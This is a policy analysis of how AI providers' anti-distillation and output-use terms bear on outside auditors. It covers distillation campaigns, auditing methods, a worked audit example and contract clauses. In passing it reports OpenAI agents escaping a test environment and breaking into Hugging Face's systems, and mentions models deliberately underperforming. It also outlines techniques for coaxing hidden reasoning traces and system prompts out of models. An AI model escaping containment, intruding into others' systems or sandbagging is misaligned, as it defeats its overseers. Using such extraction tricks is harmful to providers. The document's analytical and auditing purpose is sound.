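# Anti-distillation and output-use terms and their effect on independent AI auditing

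## Distillation, independent auditing and why they look alike

An anti-distillation term is a clause in an AI company's contract that forbids customers from using its model's outputs to train other models, usually competing ones. It usually appears among broader output-use terms, which limit how customers may collect, store, reuse, compare or publish those outputs. Providers, the companies that offer models and set their terms of use, want such clauses because a rival can cheaply imitate an expensive model by collecting its answers. But outsiders who test models for bias, danger or exaggerated claims also send thousands of prompts, keep the answers and publish what they find. A rule or filter aimed at copyists can therefore restrict testers too. It is hard to judge how often this happens, or how much it matters, without knowing how both activities work.

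### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. A developer assembles a large set of prompts, such as algebra problems or requests for working code. A script sends them to the teacher and saves each answer with its prompt. The developer then trains the student on these pairs, adjusting its parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the teacher's answer given each prompt. After enough pairs, the student handles similar new prompts more as the teacher would.

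Google researchers developed an early form of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). (Helen Toner heads a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.) Today the word mostly refers to the simpler practice of prompting one model to write training data for another. A company that distils its own model can also train the student model on the teacher's internal probabilities, which customers rarely see in full.

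Much distillation is routine. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics distil commercial models for research. Toner reports that people in the field largely accept the academic practice, so long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor. The dispute is over competitors who distil a model without permission, usually with access only to its outputs. They collect these mainly through the API, the interface that programs use to send requests to a model. This does not give them the model itself, and how much they gain depends partly on how many outputs they can gather and how much computing power they have for training. According to Toner, distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training, but it is unclear from the public evidence how large the benefit is.

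The output distillers most want is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It contains the intermediate steps, so a student model trained on it can learn the method as well as the result. Providers now often hide, summarise or encrypt these traces. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists ways round this. A distiller can ask the model to write out its reasoning on hard problems, give it draft reasoning to criticise and improve, or have it grade other answers and explain the grades in full. The brief concedes that each of these methods also has benign uses, which makes detection difficult. This admission is somewhat more credible because the Forum's members have reason to stress the threat.

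### Who tests models from outside

In the broad sense, an auditor is anyone outside the provider who tests a model to inform others. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define auditing more strictly, as rigorous third-party assessment of a developer's practices and claims, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. That definition would exclude nearly all academics and journalists, the people who depend on a provider's ordinary customer terms.

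Most outside testing is black-box, meaning the auditor only sends inputs to a model and studies its outputs. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from grey-box access, where the tester sees some internal signals such as the probabilities of individual words, and white-box access, where the tester can see the whole system and retrain it. A black-box auditor typically changes one feature of a prompt, holds everything else fixed, and looks for a difference in the answers. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single pair of answers proves little, and the auditor needs to compare averages over many answers.

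There is some experimental support for this. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers with varying degrees of bias. They then trained other networks, standing in for auditors, to estimate each classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. They varied the number of queries, the size of the auditing network and its access to the classifier's internals. More queries and more computing power improved the estimates more than access to the internals did. But access to the internals was decisive for detecting a developer who had tampered with the answers. The classifiers had only five input features each, so the result carries over to chatbots only loosely. If it does carry over, a cap on requests hurts a fairness audit more than withholding access to the model's internals.

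What an auditor can see, and on what conditions, varies a great deal with who the auditor is.

Contracted evaluators are organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models under an agreement with the provider. Under the terms described in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), evaluators may receive early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, direct access to reasoning traces, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also offers to pay them. In return, they sign non-disclosure agreements and submit their publications for approval. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026),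 until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release.

This kind of access widened during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied raw reasoning traces from their most capable internal models, along with other non-public information. The companies had no right to approve the published report, but each could redact its own information or withdraw without a public announcement. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", which it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations, including Apollo Research. Apollo's terms, set out in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), placed six people inside OpenAI for four months under scoped rules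 of access and let them explain publicly what limited their work. OpenAI's chief executive had spoken of "employee level" access, but the pilot looked much more restrictive to NPR's reporter in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Even invited investigators may be unable to query the model they are investigating. After OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved.

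Academics mostly use the same kinds of accounts and API keys as other customers, sometimes with free credits from a provider's research programme. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that this position is weak because leading models, unlike search engines, require an account, and because only the user who asked can see a model's answers, whereas many social media posts are public. Academics can therefore observe a chatbot only through an account that the provider can close. Partly for this reason, researchers have often preferred models whose weights they can download and run on their own machines, but studying these models tells them little about the closed products that most people use.

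Journalists usually have the least access. They can buy a subscription to the consumer app and perhaps an API key, which give them the same access as any customer. Research on model access seldom treats them as a separate group. Longpre and colleagues mention them mainly when discussing social media companies, whose restrictions hampered both journalists and researchers.

### Testing the app and testing the API

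An auditor may need to automate the consumer app even though anyone can buy API access, because the app and the API do not reliably behave alike. The app adds hidden instructions (the system prompt), filters, search tools, memory and software that selects which version of the model will answer. The API leaves out some of these.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the chatbot app. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The systems also ranked differently, with an average correlation of 0.52 between the API and app rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%)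 but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%). Adding publicly circulated copies of the providers' system prompts to the API requests barely changed the average size of the accuracy gap, from 6.5 points to 6.4. The researchers could not confirm that the API and app used exactly the same version of each model, so version differences may explain some of the gap. Providers have since released newer models, but outsiders still cannot see the layers between the user and the model.

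The error can also go in either direction, so a simple correction won't work. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to a user who is sliding into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another model played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and escalation, through the API as in the app, and it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the app. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the app looked worse than the API. An auditor who tested only the API would have overstated ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviour in the app and understated ChatGPT-5's.

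Research assistants carried out half of those conversations by hand in the app, copying and pasting 560 turns. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, see only one alternative for outsiders who cannot query a chatbot with a program, which is to coax it into revealing its system prompt and build a copy on a publicly available model. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such a copy may be a poor stand-in, and tricking a chatbot into disclosing its instructions looks rather like an attack itself. Wang and colleagues automated the app with software that drives a web browser, limited it to 150 queries in any three hours, and warned that providers' terms may forbid others from doing the same.

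### An invented audit of 100,000 requests

Suppose a university group wants to know whether chatbots give people different advice depending on their names. It writes 250 scenarios, such as a tenant disputing a lost deposit or a nurse considering whether to ask for a raise. Each scenario comes in eight versions that differ only in the name, which makes 2,000 distinct prompts. The group sends every prompt ten times to each of five models from five providers:

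250 scenarios × 8 names × 10 repeats × 5 models = 100,000 requests

A script sends the requests through the APIs and stores each answer with its prompt. Another model grades the answers against a rubric, recording whether each one encourages the person to pursue the claim. The group calculates how much the results differ between names for each model and publishes a ranking from most to least even-handed.

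The number sounds extravagant, but the statistics call for something like it. For any one model and any one name, the audit yields 250 × 10 = 2,500 graded answers. The standard error of the share that encourage the person is then at most √(0.25 / 2,500), or one percentage point, for this set of scenarios. A comparison between two names has a 95% margin of error of up to about 2.8 points. If the group sent each prompt only once, it would have 250 answers per name and a margin of up to 8.8 points, and a real gap of five points could disappear in the noise. Nor is the scale unusual. The design of Wang and colleagues, with 1,458 test items, five runs and seven systems, comes to about 51,000 requests through the apps and as many again through the APIs. (At their cautious pace in the apps, the invented audit would take 2,000 hours, or 83 days without a break.)

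A distiller's work follows much the same course.

| Step | The invented audit | A distillation campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | 250 scenarios, each in eight near-identical versions | Many variations on a few templates, aimed at a valuable ability such as coding |
| Sending them | A script sends 20,000 requests to each provider | Scripts send a stream of requests, often through many accounts |
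| Repeating | Ten runs of each prompt, to average out chance | Similar prompts again and again, to gather enough examples |
| Storing | Prompts and answers in a dataset, for analysis and checking | Prompts and answers in a dataset, for training |
| Grading | Another model scores the answers against a rubric | The teacher scores answers against a rubric, and the scores steer the student's training |
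| Finishing | A published ranking | A student model |

Auditing differs from distillation most clearly in its purpose and in how the data is used. The auditors use the answers as evidence to describe the five models. They are not trying to build another model, and they do not train on the answers. But the provider cannot see how the answers are used once they leave its servers, so it has to guess the purpose from the pattern of requests. If the group later publishes all 100,000 answers so that others can check its grading, someone else could also use them as training data.

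Being open about identity should do more to distinguish auditors from distillers, but auditors sometimes have good reason to stay anonymous. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese laboratories that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with resellers disguising the source. A university group can register under its own name and explain what it is doing. However, a provider that recognises a tester could serve it better answers than the public gets, and the tampering that Goyal and colleagues simulated is a version of this. Wang and colleagues opened eleven new anonymous accounts, rotated their runs among them, sent matching prompts within seconds of one another and kept their pace down partly to avoid setting off bot detection. Each choice had a sound purpose, such as preventing a model update from distorting the comparison.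 But Anthropic lists synchronised traffic and identical patterns across accounts among the signs of the campaign it attributes to DeepSeek.

Request volume easily distinguishes an audit from the largest distillation campaign, but is much less useful for the smallest. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges in the largest campaign, 650 times the 20,000 test prompts that the hypothetical audit would send to each provider. It counted only about 150,000 in DeepSeek's. Grading the audit's responses takes another 100,000 requests, so if the group uses one of the five models as its grader, that model's provider receives 120,000 in all. These requests would have a repetitive format and include a long run of rubric-based grading, which is one of the things Anthropic says DeepSeek was after. The auditor looks even more suspicious when exchanges are counted by account. The three campaigns averaged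 fewer than 700 exchanges per account, while an honest group with a single account at each provider would send at least 20,000 from each. A filter that uses only the traffic, without information about who sent it or why, has little basis for telling auditing from distillation.

Developers want to protect their investment, which Toner puts at months of research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a copied ability may arrive without the original's safeguards. The public, meanwhile, has an interest in hearing how a model behaves from someone other than its seller. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that outside testers found in models already on sale, including safeguards that failed when users wrote in a language with little training data.

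## What distillation costs model developers

A developer still has its model after a rival distils it. Any loss comes later, when a cheaper competitor takes customers or somebody misuses a copy that lacks the original's safeguards. There is little public evidence about either. There is much more about the first step, collecting the model's outputs, but nearly all of it comes from the providers, since only they can see the traffic.

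### The campaigns providers have disclosed

The best-known early accusation concerned R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of manipulating OpenAI's API to extract reasoning traces that customers were not shown. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is also probably why Google stopped showing users Gemini's traces. By April 2026, according to Toner, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each published information about distillation by Chinese companies. Anthropic's was the most detailed.

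In that February 2026 disclosure, Anthropic attributed a share of the more than 16 million exchanges from the 24,000 fraudulent accounts to each of the three laboratories. It relied heavily on metadata, the technical information that accompanies each request.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Abilities sought | Evidence for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
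| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, use of software tools | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools in long autonomous tasks | Metadata, shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product roadmap |

Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions and said that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. The MiniMax case looks the most persuasive from outside. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, the campaign moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, though many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, so this proves little alone. MiniMax's roadmap is public, but only Anthropic has the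 traffic dates to compare with it. The metadata could be decisive, but Anthropic describes it without publishing any.

The exchange counts have a different weakness. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, so the laboratories bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. Each laboratory's count therefore depends on how well Anthropic separated the two, which outsiders cannot judge.

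By September the figures were about twelve times as large. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) names Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi among the other six laboratories. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, puts the total at almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, which would make Alibaba's share about three quarters.

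If those 3,500 accounts made all the exchanges in the Alibaba campaign, they averaged up to 43,000 each, compared with fewer than 700 per account in the February cases. The hypothetical university group, which sends 20,000 test prompts from one account, falls between the two, so no fixed number of requests per account distinguishes distillers from other users.

The methods had also changed. Some laboratories fed Claude users' conversations with the laboratories' own models, according to ClawBeat. Others silently passed their customers' requests to Claude, or bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. Rerouted requests come from real people, so they should look much like ordinary use, and a bought transcript may never have passed through an account that Anthropic links to a laboratory. The published totals could therefore be too low as well as too high. They also don't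 measure how common distillation is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that began by the first week of July and aimed at the model's hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing that reasoning, without breaking encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI called the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", which is a weaker claim than saying that someone had trained a model on the results. In November, OpenAI reported closing thousands of accounts a week in coordinated networks, and sometimes tens of thousands, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

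Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Google makes the same general complaint as the other two, that distillation lets rivals reproduce advanced abilities. It is hard to believe that the harvesting is imaginary when three competitors complain of it. Their agreement is weaker evidence for any particular number or name, because the companies share an interest in the matter and at least Anthropic shares its technical indicators with other laboratories.

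### What a reasoning trace is worth

Traffic can show that someone tried to copy a model, but it takes an experiment to find out whether copying works. In an early one, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its factual knowledge or problem-solving ability. That result is now mostly of historical interest, because the models were weak to begin with and were not trained on the long reasoning traces that distillers collect today.

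Anthropic reported a much more favourable result for distillers in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026). It trained student models on reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese financial-news report on Anthropic's post, a student trained on the full traces scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%.

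The difference of 8.6 percentage points amounts to 43 problems, and it cuts the student's failures from 141 to 98. It is probably not an accident of which problems the test happens to contain. Even if the two results were statistically independent, the margin of error on the difference would be a little over five points. (Training the same student twice can also give different scores, and that margin leaves this out.)

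But both students learned from Claude, so the gap between their scores measures how much more a distiller gains from full traces than from summaries. That is a good way to judge whether hiding the traces is worthwhile, but measuring the total gain from distillation requires a third score, for the same student with no training on Claude's outputs. The meaning of the other two scores depends heavily on this baseline. If the student would have scored 70% without Claude, summaries added less than two points and full traces more than ten, so hiding the traces removes over four fifths of the benefit. If the student would have scored only 40%, summaries added nearly 32 points, and hiding the traces removes about a fifth of the benefit.

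A laboratory that could not distil Claude would spend the same computing power training its model on something else, such as its own data or traces from a model whose licence allows it. The commercial value of distilling Claude is its advantage over that alternative, so even the third score would not quite be the right comparison for a company.

OpenAI ran a similar comparison for its November report, *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It trained student models from the same base model, some on exact traces and others on summaries with final answers. The students trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to 新智元. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that they were still ahead after a light round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This comparison, too, is between richer and poorer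 training data.

Some support comes from researchers who don't sell a frontier model. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) compares training a 32-billion-parameter student model on original reasoning traces with training it on traces reworded to be less useful for training, in a way meant to keep their information intact. The student scored 54.17% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with the original traces and 46.8% with the reworded ones. The difference is only about two of the competition's 30 problems, and the researchers had an interest in showing that their method worked. But they also found losses in coding and science, which suggests that students learn from the form of the reasoning as well as its content.

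It is less clear how long the advantage lasts. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that students without the full hidden traces could improve as much after further reinforcement learning. If that holds for large commercial laboratories, a gap measured straight after distillation overstates what full traces are worth to them. OpenAI's students kept their lead, but after only a light round of reinforcement learning. According to *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, researchers have also published conflicting results on whether distillation or reinforcement learning does more for a model's reasoning. Until someone resolves that, it will be hard to say what makes a trace valuable.

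### The commercial loss

In the short run, a distiller is often a paying customer. Some accounts in the September cases used stolen credit cards, but 许 reports that when Anthropic turned distillers away, it gave up a meaningful amount of revenue on trillions of tokens (the word fragments providers bill for). Anthropic acknowledged that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing.

A company gives better evidence that it believes distillation is harmful by refusing paying customers than by only complaining about them. However, Anthropic excludes Chinese companies on national security grounds, so it would have had to close these accounts even if distillation did it no harm.

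Distillation is supposed to harm developers through competition. A developer spends heavily on research and training and recovers the money by charging more than it costs to run the model. A rival that gets part of the training cheaply through distillation can charge less or catch up sooner, which leaves the developer less time to earn back its investment. There is no reason to doubt the direction of this effect, but estimating its size would require knowing how many months distillation saved the rival, how many customers switched because of those months, and how much the distiller paid in fees. Anthropic says in its February disclosure that distillers acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of independent development, but it does not quantify either fraction or give a figure for lost sales.

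Distillation could conceivably help American developers in the long run. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert passes on a suggestion from the investor Kevin Xu that Chinese laboratories that rely on distillation will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. Cutting them off would then help American companies for a while but hurt those companies later. This would be true only if distillation displaces a laboratory's own research, and a laboratory can do both. Toner also describes Chinese AI scientists as genuinely innovative, so it seems unwise to count on distillation to hold them back.

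Toner also compares distillation with other ways developers can lose the same investment. Unlike a distiller, someone who steals a model's parameters has the entire model and can modify it freely. Thieves have already taken other valuable material. In 2023, an intruder obtained technical secrets from OpenAI's internal messages. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee of taking confidential files, many of them about AI chips. That spring, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a supplier of training data. Toner worries that a narrow campaign against distillation could draw attention away from these threats.

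### Copies without safeguards

Providers increasingly present distillation as a danger to the public as well as to themselves. The fullest general statement of this view is a brief the Frontier Model Forum published on the same day as Anthropic's February disclosure. The Forum distinguishes authorised distillation, which happens inside a company or under an open model's permissive licence, from adversarial distillation, which often involves covert access and a breach of the provider's terms. An academic who openly distils a commercial model for a study without permission does not fit either category well.

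A distiller who wants a model that codes well collects successful programming answers and has no reason to collect refusals of dangerous requests, so the student model is trained on few of them. Other protections, such as request filters and account monitoring, are part of the provider's service and do not appear in the outputs. The Forum warns that a distilled model can therefore keep strong coding abilities but little or none of the original's safety training, which could make cyberattacks easier. It makes a similar argument about scientific abilities relevant to chemical and biological weapons.

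Anthropic adds that foreign laboratories could supply such models to armies and intelligence services, and that the danger multiplies if they release a model for anyone to download. In October it wrote that distilled models have in practice been released without safeguards to match their abilities, and named Zhipu, which it accuses of distilling the cyber abilities of leading American models.

The mechanism is plausible, and OpenAI's experiment supports the part about abilities, but the Forum gives no measurements for the part about safeguards. The reasoning also has a gap. Whether a model has safeguards depends on what its developer does after distillation, and a careless developer could build the same abilities independently and release them with just as little protection. Distillation adds danger only to the extent that it gives such developers abilities sooner, or better ones, than they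 would otherwise have had, and the commercial argument depends on the same unknown quantity.

Outsiders can at least test Anthropic's claim about missing safeguards. Many Chinese models are free to download, so a tester could send the same dangerous requests to the suspected copy and the original, then compare how often each refuses. Testing the original would mean sending large numbers of alarming prompts to a commercial API and keeping the answers. Output-use terms can obstruct this kind of independent auditing, which would be a good way to check one of the main arguments for those terms.

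### How much of Chinese progress distillation explains

Anthropic says the recent advances of these laboratories depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It has a political interest in this claim because it supports American export controls on advanced chips, and critics cite good Chinese models as proof that the controls have failed. The models don't prove this if they owe their quality to distillation. Anthropic also argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, and that the controls are therefore more useful. OpenAI has also asked Congress for tighter export controls, according to 新智元.

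Toner told the Senate in April that the evidence of distillation by Chinese companies is strong and that it clearly gives them a boost, but that several other factors, some legitimate and some not, matter at least as much. She thought distillation was unlikely to be even the primary reason they keep up. Toner has no model to sell, which makes her a more neutral witness than a provider, but she testified before the Alibaba figures came out and was working from public information.

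The counts of exchanges give only a rough idea, because what Anthropic counts as an exchange could be anything from a one-line reply to a long programming session. If we assume each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens of usable text, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 300 million tokens, MiniMax's 13 million would total 26 billion, and Alibaba's 151 million would total about 300 billion. Toner says the general text that goes into a frontier model runs to trillions of words. DeepSeek's total looks tiny beside that, though Alibaba's does not. But a small amount of well-chosen data late in training can affect a model far more than its share of the total would suggest, so we cannot settle the question from volume either.

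Lambert doubts that it is always clear whether a developer has distilled a model. In Interconnects, he describes a developer who uses a GPT model to write training data for a small tool that turns PDF files into clean text. The developer then runs the tool on a huge collection of documents and trains a new model on the resulting text. GPT's output has contributed to the new model, but nobody could say how much.

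Lambert objects mainly to the word "attack", because he argues that distillation is standard practice in the industry. He includes his own work, since the Olmo models he helped build at the research institute Ai2 learned from both open and closed models. Nvidia's recent Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese ones. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk said that AI companies generally do this to one another, and he answered "Partly" when the lawyer pressed for a yes.

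Lambert thinks it is important to stop laboratories from faking identities and tricking models into revealing hidden reasoning, as Anthropic describes, but he would call this jailbreaking or abuse rather than distillation. If lawmakers and the public come to see all distillation as theft, he expects the resulting rules to hurt Western academics and small companies more than Chinese laboratories. Much of the conduct in the February disclosure is objectionable because it was deceptive, whatever the laboratories did with the answers. The distinction is also useful for auditors, because a rule against deception would not affect most research, although it could still apply to an auditor who opens anonymous accounts to see what ordinary users see.

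In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) gives a different reply, based on fairness. Klaassen notes that on 1 September the US Department of Justice supported OpenAI against the New York Times and other publishers, arguing that training a model on copyrighted text is fair use. Yet when Chinese laboratories train on American models' outputs, the US government calls it a "malicious attack". Klaassen argues that the government cannot hold both positions.

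The charge of inconsistency is hard to answer. A defender of the providers could point to the false accounts and stolen cards, but that objection again applies only to the deception, not to the training. The comparison doesn't show how large the loss is, though. Publishers and AI developers may both lose money when someone trains a competing product on their work, and whether either should be able to prevent it is a separate question.

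### What outsiders would need in order to check

The disclosures are good evidence that somebody sent enormous numbers of repetitive requests through false accounts, and that much of this was an attempt to collect training data. They are much weaker evidence of what happened next. Only the laboratory that took the outputs knows how many it trained on, or whether they helped. Without the laboratory's records, even a provider has to infer this from timing and the finished model's behaviour.

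Some of the rest could be checked without help from China. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish their rules for counting an exchange and for assigning an account to a campaign. They could report how student models perform without distillation alongside the scores for summaries and full traces, and name the base model so that others can repeat the experiment. Anthropic has also announced, citing "early evidence", that new defences have cut harvesting by 90 to 99%. It should explain how it estimates the harvesting that goes undetected.

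The metadata behind the attributions is harder to publish because it contains personal information and would show distillers how to avoid detection. An outside auditor could instead examine it on the company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement, an arrangement Toner proposes for sensitive information about AI development generally. She also warns that worries about intellectual property must not become an excuse for withholding what the public needs. The auditor could draw a random sample of the accounts that a provider closed for distillation and find out who had opened them. This would test the attributions and show how many of the accounts belonged to researchers.

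## What the contract terms forbid

Training a model doesn't always break a provider's terms, and other activities can break them too, depending on which contract the researcher accepted. Providers usually write one contract for the consumer app and another for the API, then add policies that apply to both. The contracts differ most on automation, which almost every audit needs.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, covers individual users of ChatGPT. Businesses and developers, including anyone with an API key, accept OpenAI's Services Agreement instead. Its current version also dates from 1 January, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that archives company policies. The May 2025 version contains nine restrictions on customers. The version for US government agencies, which the government approved in April 2026, has the same nine, so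 the January version very probably does too.

People who use the Claude app accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October 2025, while API customers accept its *Commercial Terms of Service*. The company's *Usage Policy* applies to both groups and to people who use Claude through a cloud provider. The latest version of that policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

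| | OpenAI, consumer | OpenAI, business and API | Anthropic, consumer | Anthropic, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building with outputs | No competing models | No competing models, except some undistributed classifiers and fine-tuning of OpenAI's own models | No competing products or services; no training of any AI model without authorisation | Same as consumer |
| Automated collection | Forbidden | Allowed "as permitted through the Services" | Forbidden without an API key or explicit permission | No specific ban |
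| Reverse engineering | Forbidden, unless the law protects it | Same, and expressly includes model extraction | Forbidden, unless the law protects it | Forbidden, as is duplicating the service |
| Limits and safeguards | No getting round rate limits or safety measures | Same, and no arranging use so as to avoid limits | No bypassing protective measures; no jailbreaking without authorisation | No jailbreaking without authorisation |
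| Publishing benchmarks | No ban | No ban, but a clause against publicity | No express ban, but a clause on reputational harm | No ban |
| Suspension | For a breach, a legal duty, or possible harm to anyone | For any breach, a legal duty, or a security emergency | At any time, without notice | On reasonable belief in a breach, among other grounds |

### Competing with the provider

OpenAI forbids customers to use outputs to develop models that compete with it. Anthropic forbids API customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service", and gives training a competing model as one example. Neither contract defines "compete". Anthropic's wider wording could matter to an auditor who sells a product or service. Suppose a small company uses Claude to grade other chatbots and sells the results through a monitoring tool. A clause like OpenAI's would not apply, because the company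 has not trained a model. Under Anthropic's clause, the company would have to consider whether Anthropic offers a similar tool, and perhaps whether Anthropic might offer one next year.

The two clauses also differ in that OpenAI's restricts what a customer does with the outputs, whereas Anthropic's restricts why the customer accesses the service. A university group that collected Claude's answers for an audit, and only later decided to train a rival model on them, could argue that it never accessed Claude to build a competitor. It would still need authorisation, because Anthropic's policy separately bars training an AI model on outputs without prior authorisation, whether or not the model competes.

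Anthropic's own help pages make this less clear. *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* says that customers can train models that don't compete with Anthropic's, but near the top it also says that Anthropic prohibits customers from using its services to train or develop AI models without written permission. The API contract incorporates the Usage Policy by name and does not name the help article. An academic could reasonably argue that the article's public statement about non-competing models is the authorisation the policy requires, but it would be safer to get written permission by email.

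Under an explicit exception in the OpenAI business agreement, customers may train models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they do not distribute the models or offer them commercially. An auditor with 100,000 answers to grade could therefore train a small classifier to recognise refusals and run it privately. The exception no longer applies if the auditor publishes the classifier so that others can check the grading. Publication would not necessarily breach the agreement, since the main ban covers only models that compete with OpenAI. But a published classifier for harmful text might compete with OpenAI's own moderation tool.

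Other providers' terms also vary in scope. xAI's consumer terms bar using outputs to develop competing models or services. Its enterprise terms also bar using a service to help develop anything similar to an xAI service, which could include a free academic chatbot that does not compete with Grok in any ordinary sense. Google's Gemini API terms, like OpenAI's, concern competing models. DeepSeek's 2025 terms, by contrast, expressly let users train other models on its outputs, and gave distillation as an example. Anti-distillation terms are common among American providers, but a company can evidently sell access to a model without one.

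These terms are also not new. Kevin Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers for *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Klyman found that companies used such policies partly to keep competitors from using their models, and rarely disclosed how they enforced them. Klyman also warned that scrupulous enforcement could hinder research access. The study covers documents, so it doesn't show how often that happened, and the contracts have changed since.

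### Collecting outputs by script

OpenAI's consumer terms forbid users to "Automatically or programmatically extract data or Output", with no exception for research, small samples or questions of public importance. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban. Its *Education Terms* repeat both this ban and the one on competing models, so an education account does not necessarily give academics extra research privileges.

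API customers are in a much better position because APIs are designed for automated requests. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* barred customers from extracting data except "as permitted through the APIs". By May 2025 OpenAI had changed the last word to "Services", which makes the exception slightly circular, since it permits whatever the services permit. The change probably wasn't meant to restrict API users, who still have an express right to use the API. It may also help customers of ChatGPT's business versions by covering export functions there. But auditors can no longer cite a clause that explicitly mentions extracting data through the APIs.

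Even when they have permission to use a script, OpenAI's business customers may not bypass their usage limits or configure the service to avoid them, and they may not buy, sell or transfer API keys. Two universities that want to run one audit faster should therefore each use their own key, and neither should open extra accounts merely to get a higher limit. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, also require customers to follow the API's technical documentation. These terms override the main agreement where the two conflict, but they contain nothing about distillation.

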